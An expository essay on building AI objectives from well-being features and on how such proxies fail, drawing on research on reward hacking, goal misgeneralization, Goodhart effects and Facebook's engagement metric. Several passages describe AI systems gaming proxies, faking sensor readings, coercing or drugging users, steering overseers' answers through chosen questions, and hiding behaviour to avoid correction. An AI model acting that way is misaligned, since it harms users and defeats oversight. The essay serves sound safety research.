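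Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, consider this trial close to an ideal test of whether redistribution increases happiness. The reporting function is the unknown relation between how people feel and the ratings they give. Suppose a poor woman's rating rises from 3 to 4 and a rich woman's from 8 to 8⅓. The poor woman seems to have gained three times as much. But if people are reluctant to give ratings close to 10, a third of a point near the top might represent as large a change in feeling as a whole point near the bottom. Random assignment shows that the money changed the ratings, but not whose feelings changed more.

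Cash transfers tend to improve well-being less in richer countries. Romero et al. (2021) estimate that transfers of money and other assets improve psychological well-being by 0.115 standard deviations in low- and middle-income countries and by 0.067 in high-income ones, although the types of transfer also differ. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The group receiving $1,000 was less stressed in the first year, but the benefit had faded by the second and third, according to the organisation's report, quoted by Futurism. The researchers also found no measurable effect on physical health.

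A trial in Nairobi shows why the control group matters. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* describes an experiment with 1,070 working mothers, some of whom received cash or time-saving services for three weeks. Their well-being improved, but the control group's improved about as much. By the end of the study, well-being, stress and relationship conflict had improved by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, more than McGuire and Kaiser attribute to cash. Without a control group, researchers might have attributed the whole improvement to the money.

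These trials give a designer some reason to put income on the list and give it more weight for poor people. They don't show what would happen if an AI made everyone richer. The AI Safety Book notes that people can become less satisfied with their own income when those around them earn more, so one person's gain in satisfaction may be partly offset by their neighbours' loss. Researchers also can't assign people at random to lose a job, marry or make a lifelong friend, so the weights for these events still depend largely on surveys that follow people over time.

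### Asking people what they would give up

Researchers can also find weights by asking people to choose between features. Suppose a woman would accept a loss of 2 points of health in return for an extra point of family happiness, but would refuse to lose 3. For small changes, family happiness must then have between two and three times the weight of health in her life. If many people make many such choices, researchers can estimate a weight for each feature without asking anyone how satisfied they are overall.

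Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot developed this method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). About 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of well-being. Their choices suggested that they gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to aspects such as family, health, security, values and freedom.

If people care about freedom or values partly for their own sake, weights estimated from life satisfaction will understate how much these matter to them. For example, someone might knowingly accept a less satisfying life to keep a promise. A satisfaction survey would record only the loss, while weights based on people's preferences would also count the value that person places on keeping the promise.

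But people can choose badly, and they have nothing at stake when a choice is hypothetical. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* tests whether people benefit more from what they value more. Researchers asked low-income Kenyans how much cash they would consider as good as an aid programme, such as gifts of poultry or farming supplies. They then randomly assigned people to receive either the programme or its cost in cash. Well-being was not discernibly higher among people who got the option they preferred.

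This result is open to opposite interpretations. The recipients may have misjudged what would make them happy, in which case their choices are poor evidence for weights. Or they may have wanted something that well-being ratings don't measure, such as a better future for their children, in which case their choices are evidence of what the ratings leave out. A designer who prefers one interpretation has to take a side in the dispute between theories that define welfare by feelings and those that define it by desires.

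Weights based on people's preferences would also have to apply one set of trade-offs to people who disagree. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of Reddit, where designers may have to trade users' autonomy against their social connection. A shy newcomer and a veteran moderator could reasonably weigh these differently, and an average of their weights might suit neither.

### Learning the score from examples

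No list of features could describe every situation an AI will meet, so some researchers have trained models to score whole situations and learn which details matter. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced the text model that gave −4.6 to pulling the trolley lever and −7.9 to leaving it alone. In *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on video clips and the emotions they evoked, and it learned to rank clips by how pleasant they were.

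The trolley scores rank the two choices as most people would expect, but their size is harder to interpret. One person dies in the first scenario and three in the second, so a model that added up harm should score the second about three times as bad. Its score of −7.9 is only 1.7 times the first scenario's −4.6.

Even that comparison assumes that a score of zero means no effect on well-being. If a model learns only to rank situations, adding 10 to every score fits the same data equally well. Pulling the lever would then score +5.4 and leaving it alone +2.1, so both would seem to improve well-being.

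The position of zero matters if a well-being model is used as an "artificial conscience", as the AI Safety Book suggests. The AI would pursue some other goal, and the model would score each action for well-being. If an action scored below a threshold, the AI would subtract a penalty from the action's value. For example, suppose an AI that entertains children values a dangerous dare at 12 points and a riddle at 9. The dare scores −6 for well-being. With a threshold of −3 and a penalty of 5, the dare's value falls to 7, and the AI chooses the riddle. If the designers raised all the well-being scores by 10 but kept the threshold, the dare would score 4 and the AI would not penalise it.

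In the trolley case, both choices fall below −3, so both lose 5 points and the check doesn't change which one the AI prefers. This kind of check is better suited to ruling out obvious harm than to choosing between bad outcomes. It can also work with a less capable well-being model, since the model only has to recognise a disaster, not find the best possible life.

A more basic problem with maximising these models' scores is that the models learn from people who read about a situation or watch it for a few seconds, not from people who live with its consequences. An evening of revision may sound unpleasant, but the student might be glad of it a year later. The AI Safety Book points out that a general well-being function would have to weigh short-term pain against long-term happiness, and decide how to treat risk and how much future people count. Larger language models encode far more knowledge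 about the world and may predict annotators' judgements better. To find out whether they predict well-being better, researchers would have to compare their scores with what later happened to people in those situations.

### Weights that inherit the errors of reports

Most of these methods ultimately rely on somebody's rating. Helliwell and colleagues openly accept this for public policy. They think a government can use a list of features to find ways to improve lives, but should use life ratings to settle trade-offs between them. They also decline to rank countries by an index of their six factors, because an index would reflect the researchers' judgement about what to include.

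The argument for a feature-based AI is partly circular. The designer turns to features because people's reports of their satisfaction can mislead, then uses such reports to decide how much each feature matters. An AI that maximises the resulting score is maximising the satisfaction that people with those features reported in the past. The AI can't influence those old answers, but any errors in them remain in the weights given to the features.

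Suppose an injury makes a person's life worse by 2 points, but injured people start rating their lives on a different scale, so their answers fall by only 1. The designer therefore gives the injury a weight of 1. The AI can either prevent one such injury or give another person a benefit worth 1.5 points, which the survey measures correctly. It provides the benefit, although preventing the injury would have done more good.

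A larger survey would give a more precise estimate but with the same error. A randomised trial would not remove the error either, because random assignment corrects for differences in who receives a feature, not for changes in how they describe their lives afterwards. Calibration questions asked before and after the injury could reveal the change in how people use the scale.

Weights based on people's preferences depend less on the overall rating, though people still have to understand what each feature would mean for them. Healthy people may fear an injury more than those who live with it, so their choices could give it too much weight, the opposite of the error in ratings. If choices implied a weight of 3 and ratings a weight of 1, a designer would at least know that the correct weight was uncertain.

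Physical measurements and official records avoid self-reports. OpenResearch collected blood samples and linked its participants to records of their health care, education and earnings. Such data can show whether a policy changed someone's health, but not how much health matters compared with an evening among friends. A designer who distrusts both ratings and choices would therefore have to use argument to decide how much weight each good gets, as Sen proposed for capabilities.

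## How do objectives built on features fail?

Even perfect weights would only help with features on the designer's list. An AI that maximises a score has no reason to protect things the score leaves out, and can often raise the score by using those things up.

### Features left off the list

Suppose a person's welfare is √health + √company, so each extra unit of either does less good than the one before. An AI has a budget of 10 to divide between the two. An even split gives the highest possible welfare, √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the AI's objective includes only health, it spends all 10 on health, and welfare is √10 ≈ 3.16.

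Now suppose the AI starts with 2 on health and 8 on company, and gradually moves the budget towards health:

| Health (the AI's score) | Company | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A developer who watched only the first three units move would see the score and welfare rise together. Nearly two thirds of the later loss comes with the last unit.

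Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. People in their model care about L attributes of the world, and the AI's objective names only some of them. They assume that:

- people always prefer more of each attribute, if the others stay the same;
- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall;
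- the objective never changes, always rewards more of each named attribute, and the AI pushes its score as high as it can go.

If the AI settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could move a little more from an unnamed attribute to a named one and score higher. This need not be a disaster, since in the example a person with no company still has a welfare of 3.16.

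Their main theorem is that an AI optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low, if an attribute the objective leaves out can fall far enough. The theorem requires that changing the world too much in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when people care less about an attribute the more of it they already have. Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete objective, whatever method the AI uses to optimise it.

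Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the recommender's objective, which are easier to measure. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented figures), welfare is 16. It would rise to 20 if all four reached 5, but it falls to about 14.1 when the recommender maximises revenue and engagement and the other two drop to zero.

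Four NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised no objection to the proofs but questioned the model. One thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that more is always better, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to real reinforcement learning. Another objected that no existing AI could perform arbitrary tasks. That objection is somewhat weaker now that companies sell general-purpose agents, although people can still stop those agents long before they exhaust every resource.

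People could also change the objective as they go. With 2 units of health and 8 of company, an extra unit of health does more good, so they would name health in the objective. At 5 and 5, an extra unit of either does the same good, so they would stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind improve welfare if the AI wastes nothing. But one reviewer pointed out that choosing the right attributes requires knowing what people care about most, which the designer didn't know in the first place. They also consider forbidding the AI to change any unnamed attribute. The same reviewer replied that if nobody had named the height of a growing tree, the AI would have to keep cutting the tree back.

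Real systems may not neglect unnamed features completely. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI that partly follows its score and partly shares its designers' real goal. If such an AI gives equal weight to the person's actual welfare and to a score that includes only health, it maximises √health + ½√company. It spends 8 on health and 2 on company, which gives a welfare of 4.24, 5% below the best possible. An AI that follows only the score ends up 29% below.

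Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair might create something new for a developer to check. If the budget for checking grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of behaviour that developers check shrinks towards zero. This assumes that each check covers only one thing, but asking whether a user's problem has gone away could reveal faults in many combinations of tools at once.

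### When features come apart

Even a complete list of features can be ambiguous. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong points out in *Reward splintering for AI design* that "happiness" labels a bundle of features that usually go together, such as feeling well, smiling and telling a survey that one is happy. Some of these features already occur without the others. A person with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Armstrong calls this separation "splintering".

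In his main example, an AI talks to people and is rewarded according to whether they then click "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed". Later the AI learns to recognise smiles, and finds that people in its training data almost always smiled when they clicked "happy" and almost never otherwise. Its reward might therefore depend on the click, the smile or some mixture of the two. Which one it is makes no practical difference until the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random.

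Suppose the AI can run a help desk in two ways. After long, friendly conversations, 90 of 100 customers smile, but 50 stay to click "happy". After short conversations that end with a large green button, 40 smile, but 80 click it. An AI that values smiles will choose the long conversations and one that values clicks will choose the short ones, but we can't tell from the training data which AI we have.

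The AI's own actions can also separate features that usually occur together. People with many visitors usually have friends, so a designer might use visits to measure friendship. An assistant that hired strangers to visit a lonely man would increase his visits without giving him friends.

Deciding how to define a feature such as happiness in unusual cases is partly a moral question. Armstrong considers people who can't form new memories. A psychologist might reasonably decide that "happiness" describes them poorly and invent another term. But if an AI maximises happiness under a definition that excludes these people, it may sacrifice their feelings to any other goal.

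Researchers have tested trained systems for this kind of confusion. In an image test called HappyFaces, every smiling face in the labelled training set has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every other face has "SAD". A classifier that relies on the words does as well on these images as one that relies on the faces, but it gets a smiling face with "SAD" written on it wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs in which water birds mostly appeared in front of water. The classifiers did well on average, but much worse on water birds shown on land.

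An agent can learn to pursue something that only coincided with its intended goal in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. DeepMind (2022) describes a more worrying possibility, in which two models behave identically in training but only one has the intended goal. The other would later resist human oversight, and this could happen even if the reward never favoured bad behaviour.

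Some newer methods look for the ambiguity before it causes harm. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) has a classifier learn several possible meanings of its labels, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots that handle objects on a table, asking people about the features that earlier demonstrations left unclear. The robots learned the right reward faster, but they had only a few features to ask about. The classifier needed unlabelled examples from the new situation, which a designer won't have if nobody has imagined that situation.

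### Would it value tiny smiley faces?

Hibbard's 2001 proposal raised the same problem. Machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines would then take what they had learned as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so such pictures would not fool it. (His later retraction concerned a different flaw, the incentive to modify people.)

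*Magical Categories* tells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about researchers who train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network succeeds on photographs held back from training but fails in the army's tests, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds.

An AI trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats faces a similar ambiguity. Its examples fit a category that contains only smiling people, but they also fit one that includes molecular smiley faces. The examples include no molecular faces, so they give the AI no reason to prefer the first category. People reject the second because they know what they want the AI to do. For a different task, such as sorting paintings, they might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

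Yudkowsky adds that learning the category of smiles perfectly would not be enough. A weak AI could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard amended his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would lead the AI to manufacture things that resembled people agreeing.

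Today's language models support Hibbard on one point, because they can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* similarly concedes that GPT-4 could explain what is wrong with making people "happy" by isolating them and filling them with opioids. But the post separates two problems that people often confuse. An AI might extend the concept of happiness in a strange way, or its training might never have connected its goals to that concept at all. Greater intelligence helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second, because an AI could understand happiness without pursuing it, just as a con artist can know what makes his victims happy and use that knowledge to rob them.

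Developers can now use a language model to score another AI's behaviour, which puts much of this knowledge into the reward. This improves on any version of Hibbard's plan that anyone could have built in 2001. The scoring model still has to do more than give a correct explanation, because the AI in training will search for whatever scores highest, including cases that the scoring model gets wrong.

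Earlier image classifiers failed this harder test. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would make classifiers as confident as possible. They found patterns that no person would recognise as objects but that the classifiers labelled with over 99% confidence.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tried to teach a language model a category so well that it would withstand such a search. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes the project, which used 4,300 fan stories about a fictional spy. The team wanted the model to continue a story only in ways that hurt nobody, so they trained a classifier to detect injuries and paid people to look for passages it missed. According to the team's paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), training on these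 passages made the classifier harder to fool, but people using a search tool could still find another missed passage in 26 minutes, up from 13. The best current models would probably do better, but an AI optimising against them would also search much faster than a person can.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Systems that aren't superintelligent, such as Facebook's News Feed, already show what can happen when a well-chosen feature becomes a target. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change the feed's goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

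Facebook could not observe whether an interaction was meaningful to people, so it counted reactions, comments and shares. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the system in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. In an early version, a like earned a post 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how close the people involved were.

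Ignoring those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 100 likes and two substantial comments would score 100 + 2 × 30 = 160. A political insult with 20 likes and ten substantial comments from people arguing about it would score 20 + 10 × 30 = 320. Both sets of comments counted as interaction, and the scoring system could not directly distinguish conversations from arguments.

According to the *Journal*, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it spread better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The documents also suggested a less public motive for the change. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, which worried the company.

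Facebook staff proposed giving less weight to the chain of reshares a post was predicted to set off, and in 2020 the company did this for political and health content. A memo reported that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. That measure was supposed to represent people's well-being, but it had become a reason not to fix a problem that might be harming them.

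Facebook answered that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that divisions in some societies had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook executive, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and correct such effects. Facebook had announced in August 2021 that it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

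The leaked documents are good evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed, but they are a selection, and estimates by political parties are not a controlled comparison. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) report an experiment during the 2020 American election in which some users saw posts in chronological order for three months. These users saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. It remains unknown whether the 2018 change made users happier, which was its stated purpose.

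### A list that overrides people

Adding company to the list repairs the health-only objective for people who want company, but it can leave others worse off. Suppose a hermit's welfare is simply √health. An AI that maximises √health + √company will spend 5 of his 10 units on visitors, so his welfare will be √5 ≈ 2.24. The health-only objective would have put all 10 units into his health, giving him √10 ≈ 3.16.

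The designer could let the AI learn each person's weights, but it would learn the hermit's from his choices and answers, which it can influence. If the designer keeps the list fixed, the AI will overrule the hermit for his own good, which philosophers call paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to act. One of his reasons was that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else does. A defender of the list could answer that some people avoid company because they are depressed, and that they may later be glad somebody came.

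Another reply is to add autonomy, a person's control over their own life, to the list. The AI would then lose points for sending visitors to someone who had refused them. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one feature can outweigh a loss in any other. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would add 5 points of health, and forcing it on her would take away one unit of autonomy. If autonomy has a weight of 3, the AI gains 5 − 3 = 2 points by forcing her. A weight of 6 would make forcing this treatment a net loss, but the AI would still gain a point by forcing one that added 7 points of health.

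The designer could instead make autonomy a rule, so that no gain in health would justify overriding an informed refusal. This is closer to how doctors treat competent adults. But the rule requires a definition of "informed", and it gives the AI a reason to talk people out of refusing, since it can score more points each time it succeeds. A stricter rule against persuasion would also have stopped an AI trainer from nudging Diana off her couch when she was tired.

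Autonomy is also hard to measure. If the AI counts options, it can score well by offering the hermit forty clubs that he will never join. If it asks people whether they feel free, it again has an incentive to influence their answers. Some people like to leave decisions to others, and an AI that maximised the number of choices people made for themselves would override that preference.

The objection is weaker when an AI improves conditions that people can use or ignore. For example, a hermit can more easily ignore a new bus route to the village than a stranger at his door.

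### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Smiles, comments and visits were all reasonable proxies before anyone optimised them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy remains safe however hard an AI pursues it. They call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one. When an AI can choose from a large enough continuous range of policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. When it can choose only from a finite list, other unhackable proxies exist under mild conditions.

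A health-only objective can work when the AI's options are limited. Suppose the AI can spend only 3, 4 or 5 of its 10 units on health. Welfare is then 4.38, 4.45 or 4.47, so the option with the most health is also the best one. The objective becomes dangerous if the AI can also spend all 10 units on health, because it would choose that option and leave nothing for anything else.

Most useful agents can't work from such a short list. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore uses a weaker requirement for proxies. It starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as how people normally drive. A proxy qualifies if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if an AI that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

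In one traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under normal driving. Some AI-controlled cars learned to block the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind them waited. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the correlation under normal driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an AI must improve the true reward:

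true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) ÷ r

The gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence and measures how far the AI's behaviour departs from the base policy, counting both the situations it gets into and what it does there. The limit applies only if the AI never does anything the base policy would never do.

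Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. An AI that gains 0.9 on the proxy with a D of 1 must improve the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If it gains 1.5 with a D of 3, this minimum falls to (1.5 − 1.8) ÷ 0.8 = −0.375, so the AI may be doing harm even though its proxy score is higher.

This suggests rewarding the proxy while penalising departures from ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five settings. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better:

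| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy, and adding the penalty prevented this. However, the table shows results for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. For chatbot replies, the true reward was itself the score of a larger reward model. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy was only slightly better than the base policy and far from the best achievable. Because the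 penalty applies to unusual behaviour, it also discourages good ideas that are unusual.

Nobody can measure r exactly when the true reward is hidden. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the AI against the worst true reward that a given correlation allows. Its guarantee is slightly stronger. In the example above, it raises the lower limit from 0.375 to about 0.46 for the cautious AI, though the bolder one's limit stays negative. The paper also has a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as feature-based objectives are. This version finds the weights under which the AI's current plan would look worst, so a designer can see which errors would matter most, but it can't show errors that come from leaving a feature off the list.

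### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy's safety also depends on how large its errors can get. Suppose an AI picks the ten highest-scoring plans out of a million, and 1,000 of the plans would each improve welfare by 10 points. If errors in the score never exceed 3 points, all ten will come from the good plans. But if ten useless plans each score 100 points too high, the AI will pick those ten.

A distribution is "heavy-tailed" if extreme values are not very rare, as with wealth, and "light-tailed" if they are, as with height. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that an AI can keep increasing welfare by optimising an imperfect reward if the reward's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to welfare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while doing no more good than the original model. The usual penalty for departing from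 the original model doesn't prevent this, because a policy can behave like the original model almost all the time and get an enormous reward on rare occasions.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chatbots, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about those two models, which were small even by 2024 standards. However, Kwa and colleagues think that errors are probably related to quality in practice, while their more optimistic results assume no such relationship.

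In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study what happens when a measure's errors are related to the true goal. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, pursuing the measure still helps, though part of each gain is illusory. They also construct a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, so pursuing the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. For example, if an assistant measures company by the hours of voices in a living room, the homes with the highest scores could be the ones with the least company, because the loneliest people may leave the radio on longest.

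Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit can't produce the catastrophic result. Limits also help with omitted features, because they break Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that more of a rewarded feature always increases the reward. Suppose the health-only AI starts with 2 on health and 8 on company, as before, but gets no credit for health above 6. It has no reason to take the remaining 4 from company, so welfare ends at √6 + √4 = 4.45, almost the best possible. With a limit of 9, welfare would end at 4.00, so the designer still needs some idea of how much health is enough.

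## Can reports and features be combined?

A designer could ask people how much health is enough. If an AI's score for its users' health kept rising while they grew less satisfied, something would be wrong with the list of features, the weights or the limits. The AI would then use measured features from day to day, and the designer would use people's reports to correct them. The difficulty is doing this without giving the AI a reason to change what people say.

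### Letting users adjust the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, propose a reward with two levels. They expect future AI agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the AI has acted. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is only guessing how the cake will turn out. Grounded rewards can use heart rates or exam results, but also someone's report that the cake was tasty.

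A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network would turn signals from the user's life, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and step count, into a reward for the agent. From time to time the user would say how satisfied they were, and the network would change which signals it used or how it combined them. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising user feedback at the top level and measured signals at the lower level.

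Suppose the reward is one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. Maya, a user, walks 6,000 steps a day and sleeps 8 hours, which scores 14. The agent gets her to walk at dawn, so she takes 12,000 steps and sleeps 6 hours, which scores 18. She complains that she is exhausted, and the network raises the weight on sleep to four points an hour. Her old routine now scores 6 + 32 = 38 and the new one 12 + 24 = 36, so the agent lets her sleep. Her complaint corrected a wrong weight, and another could add a missing feature, such as time with friends.

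The agent gets no reward at the lower level for flattering Maya, since flattery adds neither steps nor sleep. But if it persuades her that exhaustion is a sign of progress, she stops complaining and the old weights stay in place. The agent can therefore still influence the weights through her feedback. The same happens when designers repeat their surveys, but much more slowly. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that user feedback could also be the agent's single overall objective. The agent would then be maximising reported satisfaction, using the measured signals as a means.

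They report no test of the design. Their argument for its safety is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, for instance, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and say that neither method guarantees success.

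The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that if a wearable tracker counts a user's steps, a capable agent could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase their sleep, or bribe the examiner to improve their Spanish results. Silver had suggested in a podcast that an AI would adapt once it received people's distress signals. Byrnes answered that the AI could instead force or modify people to give fewer such signals.

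Byrnes doesn't think the second level solves this. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the network could combine 100 signals in any proportion, but every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them wouldn't help.

His examples make this plausible but don't prove that every combination is dangerous. Limits would remove some of the danger, because an agent has no reason to force anyone into endless exercise if steps stop counting at 10,000 a day. But they wouldn't stop it from faking steps by putting the tracker in a paint shaker. Byrnes also agrees that correcting agents by trial and error works well today and will for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour. Silver said in the podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the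 problem needed an enormous amount of research.

### Asking when the goal is unclear

Maya complains only after she has lost sleep. Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Reward splintering for AI design* that an AI should check its goal for ambiguity before acting on it.

The AI would keep several candidate rewards that fit its training examples, giving more weight to simple ones. At the help desk, one candidate rewards smiles and the other rewards clicks. Out of 100 customers, 90 smile and 50 click after long conversations, while 40 smile and 80 click after short ones. If the AI knew which candidate was right, it could score 90 for smiles or 80 for clicks, an average of 85. Since it doesn't know, it has to choose one conversation length for both. Long conversations average 70 and short ones 60, so the best it can do is 70.

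The difference, 85 − 70 = 15, measures how far the candidates diverge. It would have been close to zero in training, where nearly everyone who smiled also clicked. Once the difference passes a threshold, the AI can infer that its training examples no longer determine what it should do.

It could then act conservatively by avoiding any plan that does very badly under any one of the candidates. Suppose medium-length conversations would make 65 customers smile and 65 click. Long conversations still have the higher average, but their worst score is 50, so a cautious AI would choose the medium ones. Armstrong recommends starting with an overly cautious rule like this and refining it as the AI learns more about people's values. The rule protects only what the candidates include. If none of them includes whether the customer's problem was solved, even a very cautious AI can ignore it.

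The AI could also ask people. The most useful questions are about cases where well-supported candidates conflict, such as a customer who smiles and leaves without clicking. Armstrong reports no experiment, but similar questions helped the robots in *Asking Smarter Questions*.

If the AI can predict the manager's answers, it can choose its own goal and, without lying, get her to approve it by choosing which question to ask. If it asks, "Would you rather customers left happy or filled in a form?", she would probably choose happy customers, which supports smiles as the goal. If it asks, "Should we record a customer as satisfied without their confirmation?", she would probably say no, which supports clicks.

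Armstrong's first remedy is to give the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, and have it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. In doubtful cases, it could show people a sample question and ask whether it is manipulative. But the AI can also influence how they answer. As it learns more about people, it may be able to get whichever answer it wants using only questions that count as honest. It may also have influenced which questions people consider honest.

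Armstrong concludes that at that point people have nothing left to teach the AI, because it either already knows what they tell it or could have arranged to hear the opposite. It would have to extend its values using its own judgement, perhaps with some extra caution added at the end.

His argument is a reason to ask the important questions early, while the AI still predicts people badly. As another precaution, a commenter on the post suggested separating the part of the system that chooses questions from the part that acts, and giving them different goals. If the part that chooses questions gained nothing from either answer, it would have no reason to steer the manager, though its wording could still do so by accident.

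### Judging after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call a rating of this kind foresight, because it depends on what the person expects to happen. A chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic. The researchers instead show the rater what happened next, or a simulation of it, before asking for a judgement. The two ratings differ in whose prediction they rely on:

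immediate rating = expected utility, given what the person believes

hindsight rating = expected utility, given what the simulator predicts

The simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims about the products, so a false promise can't affect its prediction of how a product will perform. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. The chatbot may then learn from wrong predictions, but it gains nothing by trying to distort them.

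They tested the method with chatbots that advised simulated users about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shop, a customer might want a television with an 8K screen, and has to ask the chatbot, which knows the features of three televisions. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a television without the feature they need. If they buy a suitable one, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable television divided by the price they paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest 8K television costs $800 gets 0.8.

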